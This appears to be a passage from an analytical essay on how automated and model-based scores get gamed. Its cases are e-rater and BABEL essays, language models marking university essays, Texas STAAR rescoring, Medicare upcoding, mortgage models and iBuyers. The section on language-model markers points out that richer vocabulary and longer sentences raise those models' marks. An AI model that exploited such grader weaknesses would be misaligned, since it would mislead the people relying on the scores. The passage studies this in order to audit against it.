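Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* states that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because BABEL is a research tool that no student could use in an exam. Cahill and colleagues also think it unlikely that a student would produce such text in a test. The disagreement is about what the nonsense essays represent. The detector addresses essays generated by BABEL, but if the underlying failure is that e-rater rewards long words and tidy sentences regardless of meaning, a detector trained on one generator's output leaves most of the problem in place.

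Perelman seems right about this, but BABEL doesn't prove his wider claim, because a student would add rare words to an otherwise ordinary essay, where the effect may be much smaller. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Other programs may be easier to mislead. Cahill and colleagues also describe a test of three open-source programs for marking short answers. The effect of simple tricks, such as repeating words from the question, varied greatly among the programs, and nobody could have predicted it from their designs alone.

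Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general remedy, which measures how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. They represented each word as a list of numbers and averaged the similarity of every pair of words. On four of the five tasks, the BABEL essays scored so much lower than real essays that the two groups hardly overlapped. On the fifth, in which test takers summarise and compare two sources, the averages were 0.093 and 0.103, and the groups overlapped considerably. A cut-off strict enough to catch most of the nonsense there would also flag many honest summaries. The measure is still more promising than the classifier, because it could in principle catch incoherent essays that BABEL did not generate.

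### Current language models and ordinary essays

E-rater adds up a dozen or so features that its designers chose. A university can now use a general-purpose language model to mark essays instead. One might expect such a model to detect that BABEL's prose is nonsense, but it could still have subtler versions of the same fault.

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report led by researchers at the University of Cambridge, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers collected 761 psychology essays that 125 students at three British universities had submitted for formal assessment. They compared the models' marks, out of 100, with the official ones. The table gives the results for a weighted average of the three models. The degree classes are first, upper second, lower second, third and fail.

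| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

These figures may slightly overstate how well the models did. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the essays, kept the best version for each model, and reported results for all the essays, including that fifth.

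All three models gave middling marks. On average, they gave an essay with an official mark of 75 several points less, and one with an official mark of 50 several points more. A version of e-rater from around 2000 also tended to avoid very high and very low scores. Part of the pattern would appear even with a perfect marker, because the highest official marks are likely to be slightly too high (the optimizer's curse). But this is unlikely to explain all of it. The models' marks were less spread out than the official ones in every comparison, and Gemini's marks for the Cambridge essays, the most extreme case, had only about half the spread.

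The models also gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider range of words, had more complex sentences or contained more words that connect ideas. These effects were small, and the range of words had the strongest one, but human marks were almost unrelated to any of these features. A student who wanted a better mark from a model could therefore start with a richer vocabulary and longer sentences.

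OpRaise did not test whether this would work. It measured correlations in essays that students had written for human markers, and nobody altered an essay to see if its mark changed. Students who use a wide vocabulary may also do something else that raises the models' scores. A researcher could rewrite each essay with longer sentences and rarer words but the same content, then have both the models and blinded human markers judge the two versions. A challenge study could then ask students to try to raise the models' scores as much as possible. The small average effects in OpRaise don't show how much a model might overrate an essay in the worst case.

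A second model might be a poor safeguard. OpRaise reports a chance-corrected agreement above 0.74 for every pair of models, compared with 0.33 to 0.61 between the combined models and the human markers. An essay that one model overrates for its vocabulary is therefore fairly likely to score well with another, just as a molecule can score well in two docking programs that share a flaw.

An average bias in the models' marks would be less of a concern here, because selection brings out only errors that differ between essays. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on a separate study in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people did. If a tool added five points to every essay, a university could subtract them, and no student would gain by changing how they write.

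### From a known trick to a common one

A few dozen essays in the e-rater challenge were enough to show that the program could overrate bad writing by three points on a six-point scale, and to suggest what to repair. A challenge is an efficient way to find faults before a system goes into use. Like a search audit, it cannot be used to estimate how common those faults will be, in this case because the proportion of essays that mislead the program depends on who took part and what they knew.

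The writers knew more than most test takers, few of whom have a description of the scoring program, a list of its cue words and a professional knowledge of linguistics. Their success is therefore weaker evidence that pupils would discover the tricks by themselves, but once one person discovers a trick, many others can use it. A tutor who could learn from practice scores might not need the description. The writers received no such scores in the procedure that Powers and colleagues describe.

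A trick also has to be usable by people less skilled than its inventor. Any pupil can repeat a paragraph on any question, but composing prose like BABEL's from memory takes too much skill. In coursework, students can now use a language model to get fluent text on any topic in seconds. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Essays*, found limitations in how e-rater scores essays that a language model has written or heavily influenced.

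The number of essays a trick affects also depends on how many pupils learn it and manage to use it. As a rough illustration, suppose that tutors teach a trick to 10 per cent of pupils, half of those manage to use it in the exam, and it earns two undeserved points in a quarter of the attempts, which is close to the 8 in 30 of the e-rater challenge. About 1.25 per cent of all essays will then be badly overrated, more than 12 times the failure rate of the imaginary grader described at the start. A filter that catches four in five of them would reduce this to 0.25 per cent. The challenge study provides evidence only for the one-in-four success rate, and that evidence comes from unusually capable writers. Someone would have to observe tutors and pupils to estimate how many pupils are taught the trick and how many of those manage to use it.

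The GRE offers some indirect evidence that coaching can have an effect on this scale. According to a study in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, e-rater gave test takers from mainland China an average of 3.74 on the GRE task that asks for an opinion on a general issue, while human readers gave them 3.29. The difference was trivial for most other countries, including Taiwan, where test takers share the same language. The researchers suggest that Chinese coaching schools encourage pupils to memorise long passages of generic, grammatically correct text, which e-rater could not detect as off-topic. The difference was smaller on the other GRE task, analysing a given argument, where such passages are harder to fit in.

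Coaching may not be the whole explanation. A later study in the same collection analysed 4,005 issue essays from mainland China and found the same average difference, 0.45 points. These essays were longer than average and had more sophisticated vocabulary, but they also contained more language errors, which would be surprising if they were mostly memorised, correct text. Experts re-marked the essays with the largest disagreements, including some from other groups, and concluded that e-rater penalised language errors too little and gave too much weight to length. It is also unclear from the average how many pupils benefited. A difference of 0.45 points could mean that a memorised passage earned two undeserved points in about 22 per cent of the essays, or one point in 45 per cent.

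Such passages did not raise GRE scores in the way the e-rater scores suggest, because when the collection appeared in 2014, ETS used e-rater only to check a human marker. If the two scores differed, a second person marked the essay, and the reported score depended on human judgements alone. ETS had also developed software that looks for text very similar to another test taker's, which can expose a memorised passage even if each essay looks acceptable on its own. A trick helps a test taker much more where the program's score is usually final, as it can be in school tests such as those in Texas.

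A testing authority could measure the effect of coaching before relying on a program's scores. It could teach a successful trick to a randomly chosen half of a group of pupils, give the other half an ordinary writing lesson of the same length, and set both halves new questions under exam conditions. Blind human markers would supply the reference scores. If the trick raised the program's marks more than the human marks, the difference would show how much an ordinary pupil can gain from it. The authority could then watch for essays that seem to use the trick in real exams. A rising share of them would suggest that tutors had started to teach it.

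## Rescoring requests in the Texas school tests

Texas pupils take state reading tests from the third grade, at eight or nine years old, until high school. The tests are part of STAAR, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, and include an essay as well as shorter written answers. Since December 2023, a computer program has given most of these answers their final score. A school district that considers a score too low can ask for a person to rescore the answer, and districts made 64,489 such requests for the reading tests in spring 2026. This process resembles a search audit because districts look through scored answers and send in those they think a person would score higher, though nobody designed it as an audit.

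### How an answer gets its score

The program, called the automated scoring engine, learns to imitate the scores that people gave to earlier answers. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine scores every English-language answer first. At least 25 per cent of the answers then go to human scorers, whose scores replace the engine's.

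The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on 9.7 million answers, describes which answers people see: a random sample of about a tenth, some with unusual features, and those on which a statistical model predicts the engine and a person are likely to disagree. In spring 2024, people supplied the final score for 28 per cent of all answers.

Some answers automatically receive a zero without going to a human scorer. Among essays, these are mainly ones that have fewer than nine words or copy at least 80 per cent of their text from the test. In 2024, about 10 per cent of all essays and about 16 per cent of third-grade essays got an automatic zero.

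### The rules for a second reading

According to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, a district pays $50 for each rescored test if the score does not improve and nothing if it does. The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that rescoring can only raise a score or leave it unchanged.

Since December 2025, the state has also rescored some essays by hand without a request or a fee. It does this when a pupil's total is one point short of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). State law does not require such rescoring until the 2027–28 school year.

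The performance levels matter more than the points because they can determine whether a pupil graduates or has to take remedial lessons. The number of pupils who reach each level also affects a school's public A-to-F rating, and several years of poor results can lead the state to replace a district's elected board.

### What the requests found

| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
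|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2025 | 21,620 | About 6,200 by late July | About 29% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | Over 13,300 | About 21% |

The requests and the 2026 increases come from a Texas Tribune article carried by KSAT, a San Antonio broadcaster. The first row needs some caution because Dallas alone reportedly asked for reviews of more than 4,600 answers in 2024. The two figures may count different things, since one test contains several answers.

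The 21 per cent is correct only if all 13,300 increases came from requests. The article does not specify whether they include the state's automatic rescores, but they probably don't. In KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), the Northside district reports that automatic rescoring "impacted" 23 per cent of its reading tests in grades 3 to 8. If this means people rescored 23 per cent of the tests, and other districts were at all similar, the state rescored several hundred thousand of its 3.2 million reading tests. That many rescores would probably have produced far more than 13,300 increases. The agency could settle the question by publishing a count, since it already sends districts the old and new score for each automatic rescore.

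Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that an annual review of very short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, raised the scores of about 1.7 per cent of more than 1.6 million exams in 2026. That is about 27,000 exams, twice as many as had their scores raised after rescoring requests. These additional increases were unrelated to the engine.

Nearly 90 per cent of the districts that made requests in 2026 had at least one score raised. This share can be high even when most requests fail. If each request has a 21 per cent chance of success, a district that sends in only ten tests has a 90 per cent chance of at least one increase.

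### What a raised score costs

If 13,300 of the 64,489 requests succeeded, about 51,200 failed. At $50 each, the failures cost districts about $2.6 million, or $190 for each raised score. If 3,300 of the increases actually came from automatic rescores, the cost would be about $270. In general, the average fee per raised score is

50 × (1 − p) / p dollars,

where p is the share of requests that succeed. Some districts did much better than others in 2026:

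| District and tests | Sent in | Raised | Fees per raised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Over 5,100 | 34% | About $97 |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, grades 3 to 8 | 452 | 133 (29%) | $120 |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, high school English | 145 | 11 (8%) | $609 |
| Somerset | 4 | 3 (75%) | $17 |

A district that wants to spend its money well will submit the tests for which rescoring is most likely to succeed and success is most valuable. On these figures, Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City has good reason to submit fewer high school tests next year. High school English would then have fewer corrections, even if its scores were no more accurate than before.

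The benefit of rescoring usually comes from moving a pupil to a higher level. In 2025, the district sent in 59 tests from one Dallas high school, and 22 scores rose, but only seven pupils moved from failing to passing. The fees came to $1,850, or about $264 for each additional pass. Northside used a model to find schools where rescoring might help and, after considering other factors, sent in 60 tests from one school. Three reached a higher level. The North East district examined several pupils' scores, decided that requests would not benefit its scores or school ratings, and made none.

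The selection therefore depends on how close a pupil is to the next level, as well as on how wrong the score seems. An essay that the engine scores four points too low may never get a second reading if the pupil's total is in the middle of a level. The lack of requests from North East is not evidence that its pupils' scores are accurate.

The automatic rescores again changed which tests districts sent in. An official from one district told the Texas Tribune that it sent in tests two points short of a level because the state was already rescoring those one point short. Officials also said the free rescores left them more money for requests. These changes may account for part of the growth in requests and part of the fall in the success rate from 29 to 21 per cent, so the fall is not good evidence that scoring has improved.

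People also disagree about why requests tripled. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the increase to superintendents' greater awareness of the process. Rachel White, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks that teachers who read their pupils' essays increasingly disagree with the scores. Both explanations could be true, and the number of requests alone is not enough to tell them apart.

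### The errors that nobody reports

No district has a reason to pay $50 to report that a pupil's score is too high. If a district did send in such a test by mistake, the score would stay the same, and the official result would appear to confirm it. The requests can therefore reveal only scores that are too low, so they cannot show whether the engine scores too low or too high on average.

The rule against lowering scores also creates a small upward bias. Suppose two readers' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The higher of their two scores will then be too high by an average of 0.56 points. This is the optimizer's curse with two options. If a district sends in only essays that are underrated, the second reading will bring their scores closer to the true value. If it chooses essays for other reasons, such as how far their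 scores are from a level, rescoring will tend to inflate the scores.

Automatic rescoring is one-sided too. Suppose 1,000 pupils are one point short of a level and another 1,000 have just reached it. Suppose also that a second reader would raise the scores of a quarter of the essays in each group by at least a point and lower those of another quarter by at least a point. The state rescores only the first group, so 250 pupils move up, and the 250 in the second group who would have moved down keep their level. The number of pupils at the higher level rises by 250 with no change in the essays.

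These rules make appeals unsuitable for measuring accuracy, but they are defensible on other grounds. Wrongly failing a pupil may do more harm than wrongly passing one, and pupils might be afraid to appeal if they could lose points.

### Were people or computers more often wrong?

Of the scores raised in 2026, the scoring engine had given 58 per cent and people 42 per cent. The engine supplies more than 70 per cent of all final scores, but these figures do not show that people make more mistakes, because the success rates depend on how many answers of each kind the districts sent in for rescoring.

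| Share of requests about computer scores | Computer scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 80% | 15% | 43% |

The table assumes that all 13,300 increases came from requests. The agency presumably knows the real share, since it knows who first scored the answers whose scores went up.

Even then, the comparison would be unfair to the human scorers, because they get many of the hardest answers. According to the Texas Education Agency's 2024 report, when two people independently scored an essay's ideas from 0 to 3, they gave the same score to 60 to 69 per cent of the random sample, depending on the grade. They agreed on only 49 to 63 per cent of the essays that the statistical model had marked as difficult.

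### The agency's defence

One of the agency's arguments for its system is that fewer than 0.5 per cent of all open-ended answers on the 2026 reading tests changed score. This is true but gives little information about accuracy, because districts requested second readings for only about 2 per cent of the tests, and the figure counts every answer that nobody questioned as correct. The 21 per cent is not an error rate either, because it covers only answers that somebody chose to question.

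The agency also argues that scoring all the essays by hand would require four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. In a 2025 letter to one superintendent, an official wrote that districts typically appeal only when a higher score is reasonably likely. The official also said the corrections reflect the variability of judging writing, not a fault of automated scoring.

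A Texas court accepted a similar argument in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had challenged the scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. This is true of a single second reading, but blind re-judging by several people could provide better evidence.

The agency's best evidence is the random sample of about 288,000 essays from spring 2024. People scored the essays without seeing the engine's scores, and the researchers compared the two sets of scores. A final essay score combines two readers' marks, with up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for language.

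| Comparison on the random sample | Range over the eight tests |
|---|---|
| Engine and people gave the same ideas score, from 0 to 6 | 49–59% |
| Their ideas scores differed by two points or more | 7–13% |
| Engine and people gave the same language score, from 0 to 4 | 54–61% |

An exact match on a seven-point scale is a strict test. The engine consists of two models, each trained to imitate one human reader. On the original scale of 0 to 3, each model's scores agreed with its reader's about as often as the two readers' scores agreed with each other. The engine's average total differed from the human average by at most 0.21 points out of 10. It was higher on four of the eight tests and lower on the other four, so there was little sign that the engine was generally harsher.

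The agency had used some of the sample to adjust the engine, so the sample was not entirely held out. On a smaller set of essays that the agency withheld from training the scoring models, agreement on ideas was only slightly lower, at 48 to 57 per cent.

These figures suggest that ordinary disagreement between readers, combined with a rule that keeps only increases, could produce much of the overall success rate of appeals. The engine and people disagreed about the ideas score on 41 to 51 per cent of essays, and their averages were nearly equal, so people probably gave the higher score on 20 to 25 per cent. If a district sent in engine-scored essays at random, about that share might therefore rise, which is close to the 21 per cent of requests that succeeded in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the questions have changed since 2024, a request can cover several answers, and people had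 already scored some of the answers sent in.

That explanation is less convincing for the third grade. In 2025, about 70 per cent of third-grade requests across the state succeeded, compared with 29 per cent for all grades. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and 85 per cent of the scores rose, nearly 40 per cent of them by at least four points out of ten. The fee was the same for every grade. Teachers may have found underrated third-grade essays easier to recognise, but a specific fault could also have caused such large increases. The automatic zeros would be worth checking, since they were most common in the third grade in 2024.

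### A random sample that would settle it

To measure the error rate, the agency could draw a random sample from all answers with a final score, including those scored by people and those given an automatic zero. Two experienced readers would independently score each answer blind, and a third would decide when they disagreed. The new scores could be higher or lower than the old ones. They would not affect pupils or schools, so nobody would have a reason to influence which answers entered the sample.

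If about 10 per cent of scores are wrong by two points or more, a sample of roughly 3,500 essays would be enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. Estimating it separately for computer-scored and human-scored essays on each of the eight tests would take about 55,000 essays. That is fewer than the number of rescoring requests in 2026, although each essay would need at least two readings.

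The automatic zeros need a separate sample because the published agreement rates exclude them. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from one of the state's regional education centres, defends the large number of zeros by saying that pupils wrote off-topic or did not answer the question. If readers checked 3,000 automatic zeros and agreed with all of them, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at 1 in 1,000.

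The agency could then calculate how many pupils would move up a level and how many would move down if every score matched the new readings. At present, districts have a reason to look only for pupils who would move up.

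## Deployed scores whose users gain from the errors

A Texas school district that wins a rescore gains at most a better rating. In other systems, the people who supply the cases or choose among them get money or publicity that depends directly on the score.

| Score | Who selects | What the selector gains | What settles the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's risk score | Insurers, and doctors who share their income | A higher monthly payment | Medical records, if somebody checks them |
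| A mortgage's predicted risk of default | Lenders who resell their loans | A higher resale price | Years of repayments |
| A computer's valuation of a house | Homeowners | The amount of the overestimate | Resale, usually within months |
| An AI model's place on a leaderboard | The model's developer | Publicity | Nothing that everyone accepts |

Because these incentives were not assigned at random, researchers have to use a comparison to estimate what would have happened without them, and each comparison leaves another explanation possible.

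### Patients' risk scores in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for their services. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a monthly amount for each member. About 760 organisations received $494 billion in these monthly payments in 2024, according to *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026), an audit report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

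The monthly payment is a base rate multiplied by the member's risk score. A model calculates the score by adding numbers for age and sex, each serious group of diagnoses, and certain combinations of diseases. Diagnoses from one year determine the payments for the next. If the base rate is $1,000 a month and a diagnosis adds 0.2 to the score, recording that diagnosis once brings the insurer an extra $2,400 the following year. The true value is the member's expected cost, given their actual health.

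Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, studied how much private insurers inflate Medicare scores by looking at the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county. Comparing average scores in private and traditional Medicare would not show the inflation, because healthier people may prefer one kind. Suppose a county's average would be 1.00 if everyone had traditional Medicare, and private insurers record 10 per cent higher scores for the same people. If the private share rises from 20 to 30 per cent, the county's average rises from 1.02 to 1.03. It doesn't matter whether the people who switched were healthy or ill, since the county average includes them before and after.

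Geruso and Layton estimated that members of private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The difference was larger when the insurer and doctors belonged to the same organisation. This makes sense because doctors record the diagnoses, and an insurer that doesn't employ them has to persuade or pay them to record more.

Some doctors share directly in the gain. The Villages Health System, a group of medical practices, received a percentage of what Medicare paid several insurers for its patients. According to National Law Review's *The Villages Health System $541.5 Million Settlement*, the group reported itself for submitting invalid diagnoses from 2020 to 2024. Some of these diagnoses relied on changes made to medical records months or more than a year after the patient's visit. A bankruptcy court approved the settlement in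 August 2026.

Part of the estimated 6 to 16 per cent difference could come from private insurers recording real illnesses that other doctors leave out, because traditional Medicare gives most doctors little reason to record every condition. The estimate therefore does not measure the share of diagnoses that are false. A lasting change in a county's health that happened to follow the growth of private plans could also distort it. Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Fraud Enforcement In 2026* (2026) similarly notes that unusual billing patterns in fraud investigations may reflect legitimate differences between organisations. But more complete records still produce overpayments, because Medicare sets the payment for each diagnosis from traditional Medicare's records. An insurer that records more diagnoses therefore receives more than the same patient would have been expected to cost in traditional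 Medicare.

Medicare adjusts for the difference by reducing all private plans' scores by 5.9 per cent. This lowers the total bill, but an insurer that records one more diagnosis still keeps nearly all of the extra payment.

### What a targeted audit can measure

Reading medical records shows directly whether a diagnosis has support. But each review takes an expert's time and most diagnoses are correct, so the inspector general's auditors usually look first for kinds of diagnosis that are likely to be wrong, rather than sampling from all diagnoses.

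An acute stroke is an emergency that requires hospital treatment. If a doctor's office reports one and no hospital does, the patient has probably had a stroke in the past, which should have a different code that brings no extra payment. HHS OIG used this reasoning to choose cases from 2020:

| Medicare Advantage members, 2020 | Number | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| With an acute stroke diagnosis on any record | 773,999 | No error rate for the whole group |
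| In the high-risk group | 240,401 | 97 of 97 sampled diagnoses unsupported |
| All the others | 533,598 | Not sampled |

The auditors limited the high-risk group to members of two common types of plan who had the diagnosis on doctors' records from one to five dates and on no hospital record. They randomly sampled 100 members and excluded three who turned out to have other types of plan. The medical records did not support the diagnosis for 93 of the remaining 97, and the insurers could not find the records for the other four.

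The sample of 97 contained no supported diagnosis, so by the rule of three, at least about 97 per cent of the high-risk diagnoses were unsupported. (This is approximate because the auditors divided the group into strata before sampling.) The high-risk group is 31 per cent of all members with the diagnosis, so at least 30 per cent of the whole was unsupported. The sample gives no information about the rest, most of whom had a hospital record or repeated visits. If 5 per cent of their diagnoses were wrong, the overall rate would be about 35 per cent, and applying the sample's 100 per cent to everyone would overstate the errors by a factor of nearly three. The sample also gives no information about diabetes or heart disease.

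The dollar estimate is sound because it stays within the group the auditors sampled. The high-risk diagnoses brought insurers about $477 million in 2021, and the auditors estimated that $462 million of this was overpayment. The overpayment is less than the total because some patients had another condition that would have justified part of the payment. It equals about 0.1% of the $494 billion that insurers received in 2024.

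Audits of single insurers work the same way. For Priority Health, HHS OIG found that records did not support the diagnoses in 252 of 300 sampled cases, each covering one member for one year. Overpayments came to $828,010 in the sample and an estimated $4.4 million or more across all the high-risk cases. The sample accounts for nearly a fifth of that estimate, which suggests that the 84 per cent error rate applies to a small part of the insurer's business. Audits of one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan found larger overpayments, almost $180 million over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

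These audits cannot show that the insurers' incentive caused the errors. The best evidence against that conclusion is the inspector general's own *Incorrect Acute Stroke Diagnosis Codes Submitted by Traditional Medicare Providers* (HHS OIG, 2020), which examined 582 people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan after their doctors had reported a high-risk stroke diagnosis. Almost all of the diagnoses were wrong, although no insurer had submitted them. Doctors evidently confuse past strokes with current ones whether or not an insurer gains from the error.

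An insurer has a reason to leave such an error alone. It must delete a diagnosis that it knows to be wrong, so it loses money by looking for errors. In HHS OIG's 34 earlier audits of individual insurers, 1,146 of 1,185 sampled stroke diagnoses had no support, so the pattern was already known. The inspector general recommended that Medicare stop paying automatically for stroke diagnoses of this kind, which would remove a known failure without requiring proof of intent.

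### The dispute over federal payment audits

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, also audits insurers itself. A 2023 rule let it review a small sample of the members under an insurer's contract and apply the result to the whole contract. In September 2025 a federal court struck the rule down on procedural grounds, as Milliman explains, without deciding whether the method was sound. The government appealed.

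In November 2026 CMS proposed the method again. Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) reports that by then CMS had begun to audit payments from 2018 to 2021, 2023 and 2024, but had published none of the findings. CMS expected to issue the first findings, for 2018 and 2019, by the end of 2026. The payments for 2018 depend on diagnoses from 2017, so insurers will have waited about nine years to learn whether those diagnoses pass. CMS estimates that the new rule would recover about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026).

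The main dispute is over diagnosis errors in traditional Medicare. Suppose that 100 of its patients have a diabetes diagnosis, but only 90 have diabetes, and each real case costs an extra $3,000 a year. The average extra cost per diagnosis is then $2,700, and Medicare pays private insurers that amount for each diagnosis. An insurer with the same error rate receives $270,000 for 100 diagnoses, which equals the extra cost of its 90 patients with diabetes. If an audit then takes back the payment for the ten false diagnoses, the insurer is left with $243,000, which is $27,000 less than that extra cost.

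Insurers therefore want CMS to subtract traditional Medicare's error rate before it claims any money back, but CMS proposes not to. The insurers' argument has some force for mistakes that are equally common in both systems, which may include errors in recording past strokes. It doesn't justify payment for errors that insurers add by recording diagnoses more intensively.

The proposal would also let CMS sample a smaller group within a contract. That could make audits cheaper, but if CMS chose the group for its high risk, the result would apply only to that group.

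### Mortgages with the same numbers and worse borrowers

An insurer can raise a risk score by changing the record, but mortgage lenders before the 2008 financial crisis could sell bad loans at good prices even when every number in the loan records was true.

The models that investors used to predict default relied on recorded facts such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. A lender can learn more by talking to the borrower. University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives job security and upcoming large expenses as examples of this "soft" information. A lender has much less reason to collect it when selling loans to investors, who see only the recorded facts, than when keeping them.

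Suppose 100 applicants have identical records. Ninety have secure jobs and a 5 per cent chance of default, while ten have insecure jobs and a 40 per cent chance. A lender interviews everyone and rejects the ten, so 5 per cent of its loans default, and a model trained on those loans predicts 5 per cent for this kind of record. Then the lender starts selling its loans and stops interviewing. The default rate rises to 8.5 per cent, although the model still predicts 5. If applicants with insecure jobs hear about the change and come to make up 30 per cent of borrowers, the rate rises to 15.5 per cent.

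Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, looked for this change in subprime mortgages that lenders had sold to investors between 1997 and 2006. Subprime borrowers have weak credit records. As lenders sold more of their loans, the interest rate became a worse predictor of default. Once such sales became common, a model estimated when they were less common predicted too few defaults among borrowers for whom soft information was more valuable.

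Such failures can be large. In *Model Stability and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, An, Deng and colleagues (2012) estimated a default model on loans from 2003 that predicted roughly 40 per cent too few defaults on loans from 2006. This figure includes every cause of the failure, and falling house prices were an obvious one. A borrower who cannot pay will usually sell the house if it is worth more than the loan, but cannot escape default so easily if it is worth less.

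Rajan and colleagues can answer that a general fall in prices would not obviously produce errors that follow the value of soft information. This answer is incomplete, because falling prices may also hurt borrowers with weak records most. Default models have also failed in a period with virtually no private resale of this kind, so resale is not necessary for such a failure. The change in lending and the fall in prices probably both contributed, but we can't determine precisely how much each contributed from this comparison.

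### Bunching just above a cut-off

When a reward starts at a particular score, an auditor can look for cases that pile up just above it. The auditor counts the cases at each score, fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from the cut-off, and uses the curve to estimate how many cases would normally lie near it. A shortage just below and a matching surplus just above suggest that somebody moved cases across. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 65:

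| Mark | Expected from the curve | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 960 | 720 |
| 64 | 980 | 490 |
| 65 | 1,000 | 1,490 |
| 66 | 1,020 | 1,260 |

There are 730 fewer papers below the pass mark than expected, and 730 more above it. If all 730 were moved up, 38 per cent of the papers that should have scored 63 or 64 passed. The test needs no reference scores, so it is much cheaper than marking the papers again.

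*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar pattern in New York's school-leaving exams. Teachers marked the papers in their own schools and often re-marked those just below the pass mark. The researchers estimated that teachers inflated about 40 per cent of the scores near the cut-offs. The bunching of scores at the cut-offs disappeared after the state stopped the re-marking and the city moved marking to other schools, which is good evidence that these marking practices had caused it.

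Bunching alone is weaker evidence of its cause. Many American lenders used a credit score of 620 as a cutoff, and loans to borrowers just above it were easier to sell. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) found far more loans just above 620 than just below. The loans above the cutoff also defaulted more often, although the borrowers had slightly better scores. The researchers concluded that lenders had checked these borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans.

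Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, proposed another explanation. Lenders may have adopted 620 as their own cutoff, following guidelines from the large government-sponsored mortgage companies, and examined applicants below it more closely whether or not they meant to sell the loan. Both explanations predict the same jumps in the number of loans and in defaults, so an auditor also has to look at loans that lenders kept.

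A legitimate rule can cause bunching too. Texas pupils who score one point short of a level get a free second reading, which should leave a gap below each level and a surplus above it, even if every reader is honest.

A smooth distribution doesn't show that nobody is gaming the score. Medicare Advantage pays for each additional diagnosis, with no single cut-off, so inflated risk scores needn't bunch anywhere. A tutor who raises every pupil's essay score by two points moves the whole distribution, and people who don't know exactly where the cut-off lies may aim well above it. A test for bunching also misses the change that Rajan and colleagues describe, in which the recorded numbers stay correct while the borrowers become worse credit risks.

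### Homeowners who know more than the computer

Instant buyers, or iBuyers, are companies that use a computer's valuation to make quick offers for houses through a website, then resell the houses they buy. The owner avoids months of viewings and uncertainty, and the company hopes to earn a margin.

The score is the company's valuation of a house, and the selector is the owner, who can refuse the offer. The owner may know about problems that the valuation leaves out, such as noisy neighbours or a cellar that floods. An owner whose house is better than its data suggest can sell it on the open market instead. The company therefore buys too many of the houses it has overvalued, as in the example of the three selectors.

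Suppose the company offers 5 per cent less than its valuation, and owners would give up 3 per cent of the true price to sell quickly. An owner then accepts only if the valuation is at least 2 per cent too high. If valuation errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the results before any other costs are as follows:

| Standard deviation of the error | Owners who accept | Average overvaluation of houses bought | Company's margin |
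|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 25% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 34% | 5.3% | −0.3% |
| 7% | 39% | 6.9% | −1.9% |

A random audit would find no bias in any of these valuations. Lower offers don't help much. With errors of 7 per cent, a company that offers 10 per cent below its valuation still loses 0.7 per cent on the average house it buys, because only owners of badly overvalued houses accept. If it offered 20 per cent below, it would make 0.7 per cent, but fewer than one owner in 100 would sell.

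Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) studied these companies in *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?*, using American data from 2013 to 2018. The companies earned a spread of about 5 per cent between buying and selling prices. A simple statistical model explained their prices well, which is consistent with their relying on algorithms. They also chose markets where houses sold quickly and automated valuations had small errors. In a radio report by Vanek Smith and Ma, Matvos described such places as having standardised housing in a fairly narrow price range.

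The researchers then built a mathematical model of the market to see what larger errors would do. In an article for Columbia Business School, one of them writes that an error just above 5 per cent of a house's value can attract enough problematic houses to make the companies' market share collapse. The invented example above also has a break-even point near 5 per cent, but this is a coincidence.

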